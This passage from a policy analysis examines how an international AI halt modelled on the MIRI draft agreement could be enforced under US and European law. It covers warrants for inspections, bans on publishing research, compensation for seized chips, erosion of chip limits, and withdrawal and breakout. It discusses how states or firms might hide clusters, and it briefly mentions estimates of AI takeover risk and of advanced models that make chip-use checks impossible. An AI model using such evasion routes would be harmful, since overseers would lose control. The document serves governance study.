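In September 1975, a federal safety inspector asked to see the working areas of an electrical and plumbing firm in Pocatello, Idaho. Nobody had complained about the firm; it had come up in the agency's selection process. Bill Barlow, who ran it, refused because the inspector had no warrant. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld his refusal in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), holding that the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches protects business premises as well as homes.

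But the warrant the Court required is easy to get. The agency only has to show that it chose the site by reasonable standards, and it needs no evidence of a violation. A judge can sign the warrant without telling the owner, so the visit remains a surprise. The thousands of random visits in Parshall's calculations could probably go ahead on such warrants.

In "closely regulated" industries, inspectors may not need a warrant. The U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987) concerned a Brooklyn junkyard where police had found stolen cars during an inspection without a warrant. The Court allowed such inspections on three conditions. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the trade, the inspections must be necessary to that regulation, and the statute must give owners notice of the inspections and limit their time, place and scope. The regulation can be fairly new,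 because the Court decided in a 1981 case about stone quarries that the regularity and pervasiveness of regulation matter more than its age.

By 2015, the U.S. Supreme Court had treated only four industries as closely regulated (liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards). In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* that year, it declined to add hotels and struck down a rule that made them show their guest registers to police on demand. An owner who refuses such a demand must be able to have a neutral official review it before facing a penalty.

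A cloud data center is currently more like a hotel than a mine, because few rules apply specifically to it and its records are mostly about its customers. Congress could change that by licensing every site above a certain size and specifying what inspectors may examine and when. Warrantless inspections of large AI data centers would then have a good chance of being upheld in court. A university department with three AI servers would fit the warrant exception for closely regulated industries less well, so inspectors would probably need a warrant there. State law can also be stricter than federal law. In 1992, New York's highest court rejected the exception, as applied in *New York v. Burger* (1987), under the state constitution. That ruling would matter if state police carried out some of the inspections.

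Congress has already applied this system to foreign inspectors. Under the 1998 law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, the government first asks the owner for consent. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, a federal magistrate can issue an administrative warrant much like the one in Barlow's case. For a challenge inspection without consent, the government must show probable cause and get a criminal warrant. An FBI agent accompanies the inspectors, but staff from the environmental and workplace safety agencies may not join them, which helps keep the visit from becoming a search for unrelated offenses. Owners can seek compensation from the United States for property lost through an inspector's actions.

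An AI treaty could borrow most of this procedure, but the MIRI draft allows challenge inspections based on "credible" information. An anonymous tip might meet that standard and still fall short of probable cause, and officials would have only 24 hours to get the warrant. The 1998 law also lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, although Scher notes that the convention gives governments no right of refusal. A similar clause in an AI law would do more to protect a secret government cluster than a private citizen, and China would probably want one too.

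European competition law relies more on court review after an inspection. European Commission officials can enter a company's offices on the Commission's own written decision, without a judge's approval unless national law requires it. The company can challenge the decision in court later. The officials need a national court's permission before they search a director's home.

### Searching a researcher's home

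American law also protects homes more strongly than businesses. The Supreme Court generally requires a warrant to search a home, even where a statute could authorize warrantless inspections of businesses. Housing inspectors can get a warrant because of a building's age or condition, without suspecting the people who live there. But investigators looking for evidence of a crime need probable cause, and under the MIRI draft, governments would prohibit some research by law.

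Probable cause to search a home office would be hard to establish. Owning an AI server isn't evidence of a violation, since the draft allows small clusters, and neither is having once worked for OpenAI. Investigators would probably need an informant, incriminating messages or a purchase traced to a known violator.

Some methods of deciding which homes to search legally count as searches themselves. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that federal agents needed a warrant to point a thermal camera at a house where they suspected someone was growing marijuana under lamps. The same rule would apply to an infrared survey of a residential street for hidden AI servers. An aerial survey of factories would probably be lawful without a warrant, since in 1986 the Court allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to photograph a Dow chemical plant from an aircraft.

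In 2018, a federal appeals court ruled that recording a household's electricity consumption every 15 minutes was a search, but a reasonable one, partly because the city utility was not collecting the data to prosecute anyone. That justification would be weaker if the utility routinely passed its readings to AI inspectors.

Interviews raise another constitutional problem. Researchers can refuse to answer questions if their answers could help convict them in an American court. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Balsys* (1998) that this protection doesn't extend to prosecution abroad. A court could therefore order an engineer who has immunity in the United States to testify about work for which China might still prosecute them.

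### Could a ban on research or publication stand?

The MIRI draft would stop people from publishing or teaching prohibited research, and one of Scher's mechanisms would have authorities review some papers before publication. American courts call such review a prior restraint and rarely allow it.

The closest precedent comes from nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about weapon design is "born secret", meaning the law restricts it from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out from public sources. In 1979, *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to print an article in which Howard Morland explained how a hydrogen bomb works, based on public sources and interviews. The government sued, and in *United States v. The Progressive* a federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily blocked publication, partly because the harm from wrongly allowing it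 could never be undone. About six months later, a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. The government dropped the case before any higher court ruled, so it remains unclear whether the "born secret" rule is constitutional.

Publishers of computer code had more success in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export license, as an arms dealer would. A district court held that source code is speech. In 1999, two of three appeals judges agreed that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, because they gave officials too much discretion and didn't assure applicants of a quick decision or court review. The appeals court withdrew that opinion for rehearing by a larger panel, but the government relaxed its rules and the case ended in 2003 without a final ruling on the question. Another appeals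 court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. Judges have been more willing to let governments regulate what a program does than what its text communicates.

The more closely a research ban concerned the use of chips, the easier it would be to defend. A limit on training compute restricts an activity regardless of what the researcher thinks or writes, and governments already restrict dangerous laboratory work. A ban on publishing better training methods would restrict papers because of their content, so the government would have to show that the ban served a compelling need and that no less restrictive measure would meet it.

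A short list of techniques that could let someone build a catastrophic system on a few servers might survive that test. The MIRI draft's much wider category, research that materially advances AI toward superintelligence, probably would not, because a careful professor could not be sure what it covered. If the government reviewed research before publication, it would need at least to meet a short deadline, justify each refusal, and give researchers quick access to a judge, and the review would still not affect methods already in print.

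European law gives governments more room to restrict research. Germany's constitution protects freedom of scientific research, yet a 1990 law punishes some work on human embryos with up to three years in prison. The European Convention on Human Rights permits limits on expression that are necessary in a democratic society for purposes such as national security. A narrow ban on AI research could plausibly meet that test if the government had good evidence of the danger.

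### Paying for the chips

Consolidation raises an easier constitutional question, because the Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use if it pays. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court confirmed that this rule covers movable goods. The federal government had required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, and the Court held that the government owed them compensation. Forcing a university to send its servers to a distant data center looks similar.

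The government could answer that owners keep their chips and can use them remotely, so the treaty only regulates their use, which often requires no payment. An engineer who studies the hardware itself would have a strong reply, because that work requires physical access. Owners might also seek compensation for monitoring equipment they had to install. In 1982, the Court ruled that New York had taken a landlord's property by making the landlord accept a cable company's small box on the roof. But in 2021 it indicated that safety inspections generally aren't takings when a business accepts them as a condition of a license. European human rights law also normally requires payment when a state takes property outright, but gives states more freedom to restrict how owners use it.

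Compensation for relocation would probably be modest, since most owners would keep their asset and lose only convenience. But if the shutdown were permanent, buying out a million H100s at $500,000 per 16 would cost about $31 billion. Property law would make a halt more expensive without preventing it, whereas free-speech law could block a publication ban no matter how much the government was willing to pay.

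### The critics' case

Critics tend to worry more about where enforcement would lead than about any single inspection. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably fail or backfire, concentrate power and perhaps reverse some of the Enlightenment's gains. He would regulate how people use AI and leave its development open. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), similarly object that restricting powerful AI to a few hands is hard to enforce and makes society more fragile. They would rather make society more resilient to misuse. Milton Mueller, who warns about total control of the world's computers, and the National Institute for Public Policy, which objects to capping a general-purpose technology, have raised similar concerns.

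Together, these critics make a powerful argument. Training AI is a form of ordinary computing, and millions of people have the machines and skills to do some of it. As methods improve, reaching a given level of ability takes fewer chips, so a lasting halt has to cover smaller machines and more people. Each violator who escapes gives officials a reason to seek new powers. Eventually, officials would decide which calculations people may run and which scientific ideas they may publish, and much of their evidence would be secret.

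The MIRI drafters' own text supports part of this. Scher and colleagues expect the halt might have to last for decades and write that its research restrictions "may eventually expand".

American prosecutors have already applied a disarmament law to a private dispute. They used the 1998 chemical weapons law against Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman who had put irritating chemicals on the car, mailbox and door of her husband's lover. The victim suffered a minor burn on one thumb, and a judge sentenced Bond to six years in prison. In 2014, after Bond had spent years in prison and in court, the Supreme Court ruled that the law did not cover such a case.

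Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope dispute the need for such powers. In *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), they put the risk of an AI takeover at about 1 percent, partly because developers can inspect and adjust a model's internal workings in ways nobody can with a human brain. Scher and colleagues think even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. Much of the disagreement about liberty therefore comes from disagreement about how dangerous AI is, though even a 1 percent risk is large when the possible loss is so great.

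### How good are the replies?

Supporters of a halt point out that government inspectors already work inside some industries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, as Scher notes, and federal inspectors have checked animals and carcasses in slaughterhouses under a law passed in 1906. Few people regard either practice as tyranny. These precedents are a good answer to objections about large data centers, which have corporate owners and could operate under a license, but not to objections about research. Unlike meat inspectors, inspectors of research might monitor what people read and write to colleagues, and might report to a foreign competitor.

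A second reply is that enforcement would affect few people. If restricted research means only frontier training methods, the people directly restricted would be few, about 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies. But enforcement would also affect the friends and colleagues who write to a monitored engineer, and everyone whose requests to AI models would pass through a filter.

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk" but think the current trajectory creates more, because advanced AI could enable mass surveillance, propaganda and police-state oppression. This is plausible, since a dictator now needs many police officers and soldiers, who sometimes refuse to cooperate, and more capable AI systems could make them unnecessary.

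Their comparison only partly answers the critics' argument. A halt would leave in service today's models, which can already read private messages on an enormous scale, and some of the proposed monitoring would use them to do so. The comparison also depends on the halt succeeding. If the halt collapsed after five years, governments would have the new surveillance powers and would soon have the more capable AI as well. The comparison would not settle a court case either, because judges would ask whether each measure was justified and would not weigh the whole treaty against a future without one.

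### Which safeguards would help?

Judicial approval, which Scher suggests for international search warrants, is the most familiar safeguard. It works best when the judge considers one place and one suspect, and it can fail when judges approve a whole program, as they do in American foreign intelligence surveillance. Under Section 702, agencies may target only foreigners abroad, and a special court reviews the rules each year. Yet in 2021 the FBI searched the collected messages for information about Americans roughly three million times, more than half of them in a single hacking investigation. The court's general approval had not prevented this, but the bureau then tightened its procedures, and the detailed limits on each search cut the annual number to about 57,000 by 2023.

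Automated checks that report only violations, such as Scher's code review, could reduce what human inspectors see. The Supreme Court held in 2005 that letting a trained dog sniff a lawfully stopped car is not a search, because the dog reveals only the presence of illegal drugs. A government might argue the same for automated code review, but the comparison is weak because the software has to read all the code to find violations. In 2013, the Court also refused to let police take such a dog onto a suspect's porch without a warrant. If the software examined 100,000 code changes each day and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, inspectors would have 100 innocent cases to review daily.

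In *New York v. Burger*, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that police officers could carry out administrative inspections and use evidence of other crimes they found, so limits on sharing what inspectors find would have to come from the treaty or from Congress. A data center holds evidence about thousands of customers, so an AI law would need to bar inspectors from passing on anything unrelated to the treaty, perhaps with an exception for threats to life. The MIRI draft's rule that the United States and China receive everything would have to change.

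Expiry dates force lawmakers to reconsider a power, but they don't guarantee that it ends. The Patriot Act, passed weeks after the attacks of September 2001, set 16 surveillance provisions to expire. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006, and the other two lapsed in 2020. An AI treaty would need to keep some monitoring for as long as the halt continued, but it could set separate, shorter time limits on the harshest powers, such as sting operations, and require officials to show what each had found before it could be renewed.

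### Government evaluators inside AI companies

Congress is already considering a domestic law that would put officials inside AI companies. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and one Republican outlined on 19 November. The three published a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

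*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that government evaluators working inside AI companies would test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limits on the inputs to frontier model development. If those inputs included computing power, the center could impose something close to a national compute cap. It could also require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research.

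These powers would intrude deeply on a few companies but hardly at all on private homes. The evaluators would report to the American government, so companies would have less reason to fear their methods reaching a Chinese competitor. The sponsors promise due process, with civil penalties for violations and emergency powers reserved for serious and immediate danger. States could still adopt stronger rules.

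Blocking a company from publishing a model's weights could raise the same free-speech question as Bernstein's encryption program did. A court might decide that weights are mainly functional and communicate very little, which would help the government's case.

The draft's emergency powers would begin almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start, which Hashim and colleagues consider the draft's biggest problem. Two competing bills would rely on independent organizations to check models. One, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before any release of an advanced model.

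The SAFE AI Act alone would not satisfy a rival government, which would have to rely on Washington's account of what the evaluators found. But it could make a later treaty easier to enforce. Once federal officials regularly worked inside AI companies under detailed rules, the government could argue more convincingly that frontier AI was a closely regulated industry, where inspectors may not need a warrant.

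## How do the length and scope of a halt change the monitoring it needs?

If a halt lasted long enough, a law written for a few large AI companies would have to cover other chip owners too. Training methods keep improving, so each year a developer needs fewer chips to reach a given level of ability. To maintain the same assurance, inspectors would have to look for smaller clusters, which more people own.

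### How a chip limit erodes

Suppose a halt begins with a limit of N₀ chips, the largest group that anyone may hold unmonitored. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years the same protection requires a limit of

N₀ / rᵗ

The MIRI draft sets the initial limit at 16 H100-equivalents, which would need about two years to finish a banned training run. Scher and colleagues put r at 3, so the limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year, fewer than two after two years, and one after about two and a half years. If restrictions on research cut r to 1.3 (an illustrative figure), the limit would not reach one chip for about 10.6 years.

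A single H100 is still expensive, but another year or two at r = 3 would lower the limit to the level of a good gaming computer. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and write that doing so is "certainly not morally desirable" even if it would work. These objections are a large part of their case for restricting research.

The formula assumes that the starting limit is right, that a cheater would wait two years for a result but no longer, and that progress is smooth and equally fast at every scale. But another advance as large as the transformer, which cut the necessary computation about sevenfold, would immediately lower the limit from 16 chips to about two.

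### How fast do training methods improve?

The draft's threefold figure comes from a 2024 analysis of language models released between 2012 and 2023 and covers only the main training run. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites it alongside two other estimates of three- to fourfold a year, but the three figures describe different things. One of the other two is an informal guess by Amodei and the other is based on the falling price of running models, so they only weakly support a figure about training.

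Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds gains of fourfold to eightfold a year, depending on which family of models it uses as a reference. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold when later stages of training are included, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates twentyfold, with a wider range of 2 to 200. Its author, Scher, also co-wrote the draft agreement, so one of the drafters now thinks this kind of progress is much faster than the draft assumes.

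Scher's estimate measures how much less computation it takes each year to match a test score that an earlier model has reached. In one example from the full post, a small Qwen3 model from the Chinese developer Alibaba outperformed a much larger Qwen2.5 model released seven and a half months earlier, using about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP of training computation, roughly a tenth as much. The MIRI draft would have banned the older model's training run and allowed the newer one's, subject to approval. But the method is sensitive to single models, and its results range from a twofold to a 30,000-fold reduction a year, depending on the test score chosen. Newer models may also owe some of their scores to practice on similar questions.

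Catch-up is the right measure if the worry is that someone will repeat what frontier companies have already done, but it is less suitable for abilities that no model yet has. Part of the reduction in computation comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's answers. Epoch AI cites an early case that kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with 3 percent of the computation. During a halt, a cheater could still distill existing models, but would have no superintelligence to distill.

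The best reason to expect slower erosion is that some methods help mainly at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* could account for less than a 100-fold gain in small experiments from 2012 to 2023, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. A 100-fold gain over eleven years is about 1.5-fold a year, and at that rate the limit would take six or seven years to fall to one chip.

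But the experiments were very small, using at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in 17 minutes. In two years that chip could perform about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Epoch AI calculates that the study's extrapolation implies gains of about 2.2-fold a year at roughly that scale. The study also did not test improvements in data or post-training. Epoch AI thinks better data explains much of the recent progress, since models improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation.

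People also keep improving methods on hardware the draft would leave unmonitored. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* describes a public contest to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 as fast as possible on eight H100s. The contest cannot show which winning tricks would still help a frontier model.

| Yearly fall in computation needed (r) | Where the figure comes from | Time for a 16-chip limit to reach one chip |
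|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Illustration of successful research limits | 10.6 years |
| 1.5 | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, upper bound from small experiments | 6.6 years |
| 2.2 | The same study, extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP | 3.5 years |
| 3 | MIRI draft | 2.5 years |
| 10 | Epoch AI, best guess | 1.2 years |
| 20 | MIRI, later estimate of catch-up | 11 months |

To lower r from 3 to 1.3, restrictions on research would have to slow progress by a factor of about four. Larsen estimates that giving AI researchers a tenth of the computing power would make an AI-driven surge in progress unfold about six times more slowly, with a plausible range of 3.5 to 8. That estimate is for a different situation, but it suggests that a fourfold slowdown is possible. If progress is really twentyfold a year, however, the same slowdown would leave r at about 2, and the limit would fall to one chip in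 four years.

### Better chips make the cluster easier to hide

The draft sets its limit in H100-equivalents, so a chip faster than an H100 counts as more than one. But as chips improve, a cluster with the same computing power still becomes smaller and uses less electricity. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing power per watt grows 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, the electricity needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 1.6 × r each year.

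Sixteen H100s, with cooling, draw about as much power as 20 American homes. At r = 3, a cluster with the same potential would draw less than one home's worth after two years. At r = 1.3, reaching that level would take about four years. If chips also stopped improving, it would take more than eleven years, which is why Article VIII of the draft also restricts work on more efficient AI chips.

### Months, years and decades

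Monitoring known large data centers could be enough for a halt of a few months aimed at the largest training runs, since even a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need almost four months to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Even if methods were improving tenfold a year, they would improve less than twofold in three months.

For a halt of several years, the starting limit matters a great deal. Suppose the parties begin by monitoring only clusters of more than 10,000 chips, which intelligence services can probably trace. The limit would have to fall to 1,000 chips, a size at which satellites are of little use, after one year at r = 10, two years at r = 3 or almost nine years at r = 1.3. After five years, it would be about 40 chips at r = 3 and about 2,700 at r = 1.3. So a halt of this length can avoid a search of small firms and universities if the limit starts high and research slows sharply,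 but probably not otherwise.

Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially yet still be too short, and they want an agreement that could last for decades. Over 20 years, a limit that began at 16 chips would stay above one chip only if the computation needed fell by a factor of less than 1.15 a year. A limit that began at 10,000 chips could withstand a factor as high as 1.58. Nobody has shown that a ban could slow research that much for that long, and people do not forget useful methods once they have been discovered.

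Stopping the production of AI chips would help, because existing chips wear out. But factories would presumably keep making ordinary computers, which would eventually become dangerous if AI methods kept improving. A decades-long halt therefore needs lasting control over research or, failing that, control over consumer hardware, which Scher and colleagues reject.

### What should the halt cover?

The effect of a halt's length depends on its scope, because rules that are easy to check at a data center may do nothing to slow research elsewhere.

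| Scope | What inspectors must verify | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|
| All AI chips off | Declared chips have no power, and nobody is running a secret cluster | Everyone who uses AI, and every owner of a sizeable cluster; inspectors learn almost nothing about anyone's work |
| Inference only | Chips run approved models and train nothing; if those models can do AI research, they are not doing it | AI and cloud companies, plus users if someone screens their requests |
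| Training under a cap | The total computation and methods of each run, and that nobody has split or hidden one | Developers; under a low cap, also universities and small firms |
| Slower pace through limits on research computing | How much computing power each company gives to research, and that it has no other chips | A few leading companies and their staff, in considerable detail |

Even if every cluster above the limit were switched off, people could still develop better methods on smaller ones, unless a separate rule restricted research.

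Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, gives the example of a rule that companies may use no more than 10 percent of their computing power for AI research. Auditors would check each company's account of how it used its chips. Lifland argues that nearly every slowdown short of a shutdown needs this kind of accounting, because a company can evade almost any rule by doing the forbidden work on chips the auditors cannot see.

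Even a modest rule, such as a delay before a company uses a new model internally, would require auditors to tell the company's internal work from its customers' work. They would also have to check that the company was not using a publicly released model, whether its own or a competitor's, to do its research.

In return, limits on research computing lower r itself. If governments only delay large training runs, Lifland warns, companies build up a "software overhang" of better methods they have not yet used. At r = 3, a two-year delay would leave a ninefold gain available to the first run after the ban, or to anyone who stole the methods in the meantime. A limit that slows research exposes more about a few companies to inspectors now, but it delays the point at which inspectors must monitor everyone else.

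AI Frontiers proposes more intrusive monitoring, with inspectors reading companies' logs and code. Governments could then limit how long AI agents work without supervision, or decide which abilities post-training may improve. For example, they could allow training in medicine but restrict general coding ability. Such detailed rules would preserve more useful work than a cap on total computation, but inspectors from a rival country would have to read the training data to enforce them.

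### Why the starting date matters

In the formula, delaying a halt has the same effect as lengthening it, except that nobody restrains research during the delay. A 16-chip limit lasts 10.6 years at r = 1.3 before it reaches one chip. If governments first wait two years at r = 3, it then lasts just over two years at r = 1.3. Some of that delay has already happened. At the draft's rate of progress, a 16-chip limit that was appropriate in August 2025 should have fallen to about four chips by December 2026, which leaves roughly five years at r = 1.3.

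There will also be more hardware to find. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If the world's total stock grew at the same rate, a project that hid 1 percent of it would have about six times as much computing power after a two-year delay. Scher and colleagues think large secret state facilities probably do not exist yet, but that governments may build them as they come to see AI as strategically important.

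Monitoring would have to change most once a model exists that is dangerous to run, because inspectors would then have to control its use as well as new training. Scher and colleagues say this would take "more invasive measures". If the model can do AI research, it could also speed up the search for methods that need fewer chips. Scher and colleagues warn that checking what chips are used for might eventually become impossible.

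There is a serious case, especially for people who dislike intrusion, for delaying a halt until chips have reliable built-in controls, because monitoring could then reveal much less about each company. Those controls may be two to five years away, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that producing new chips with them might take another four years.

AI Frontiers replies that governments can start with human inspectors and develop better tools during the halt, since inspection inside the companies could support "many years of delay". This addresses the concern about timing better than the concern about secrecy, because a rival's inspectors will remember what they read in the first year. But delaying the halt also reduces privacy, because a later halt has to monitor smaller owners of computing hardware and perhaps the users of AI models too.

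Governments could set up a register of chips before better tools exist. Scher and colleagues expect that engineers could fit controls to existing chips within one or two years if governments were already tracking those chips, so an early register would shorten the most intrusive period.

### Entering in stages

Scher and colleagues describe one way to build up to a halt, as a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. In the first stage, the United States and China would issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips. In the second, they would set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems and data centers, and give notice of large training runs. They would not negotiate limits until the third stage, when they would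 also test ways of checking how chips are used. The full agreement would take effect in the fourth. The last two stages cover making superintelligence safe and eventually building it.

The early stages require little of private people and would show whether each government reports honestly on sites the other can already see. But a government that expects a cap could use those years to hide chips, a risk Scher and colleagues acknowledge when they discuss collecting chips in phases. A gradual start also lets the initial limit erode, so it works best if governments begin restraining research or large training runs before the full system is ready.

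### Duration, withdrawal and breakout

Article XV gives the MIRI agreement unlimited duration. Its drafters suggest that leaders might lift the restrictions after AI safety researchers had built a record of solving problems over several years and experts agreed that their methods worked. Leaders might also want solutions to unemployment or the concentration of power first. Nobody can predict when these conditions would be met, so people under monitoring would not know when it would end.

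The Executive Council would hold a review conference every three years. If the computation needed for a given capability fell threefold each year (r = 3), it would fall 27-fold between conferences. The technical body would therefore have to test newly trained models and adjust the limits more often than that. But either superpower could veto a lower limit, which would leave the inspectors enforcing one that no longer offered much protection.

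A party could withdraw with 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. During that year, under inspectors' oversight, it would have to send its sizeable AI clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to a place abroad that the Council approved, or make them permanently unusable. Other countries could still use force against the former member if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say these terms go beyond what they found in earlier treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice.

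A government that wanted to leave so it could race ahead would have little reason to obey. By the draft's calculations, a country with a million H100-equivalents in its declared data centers could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in little more than a day. Inspectors might see it happen, but the other parties would have almost no time to respond. Scher and colleagues point to North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons program despite sanctions.

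They mention stronger barriers that the draft leaves out. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters. New chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep working, or the parties could keep important data centers in third countries, which could seize them. Any of these would make breakout harder without anyone reading a company's code or a researcher's messages. But hospitals, banks and armed forces that depended on AI would then rely on a rival government not to turn it off.
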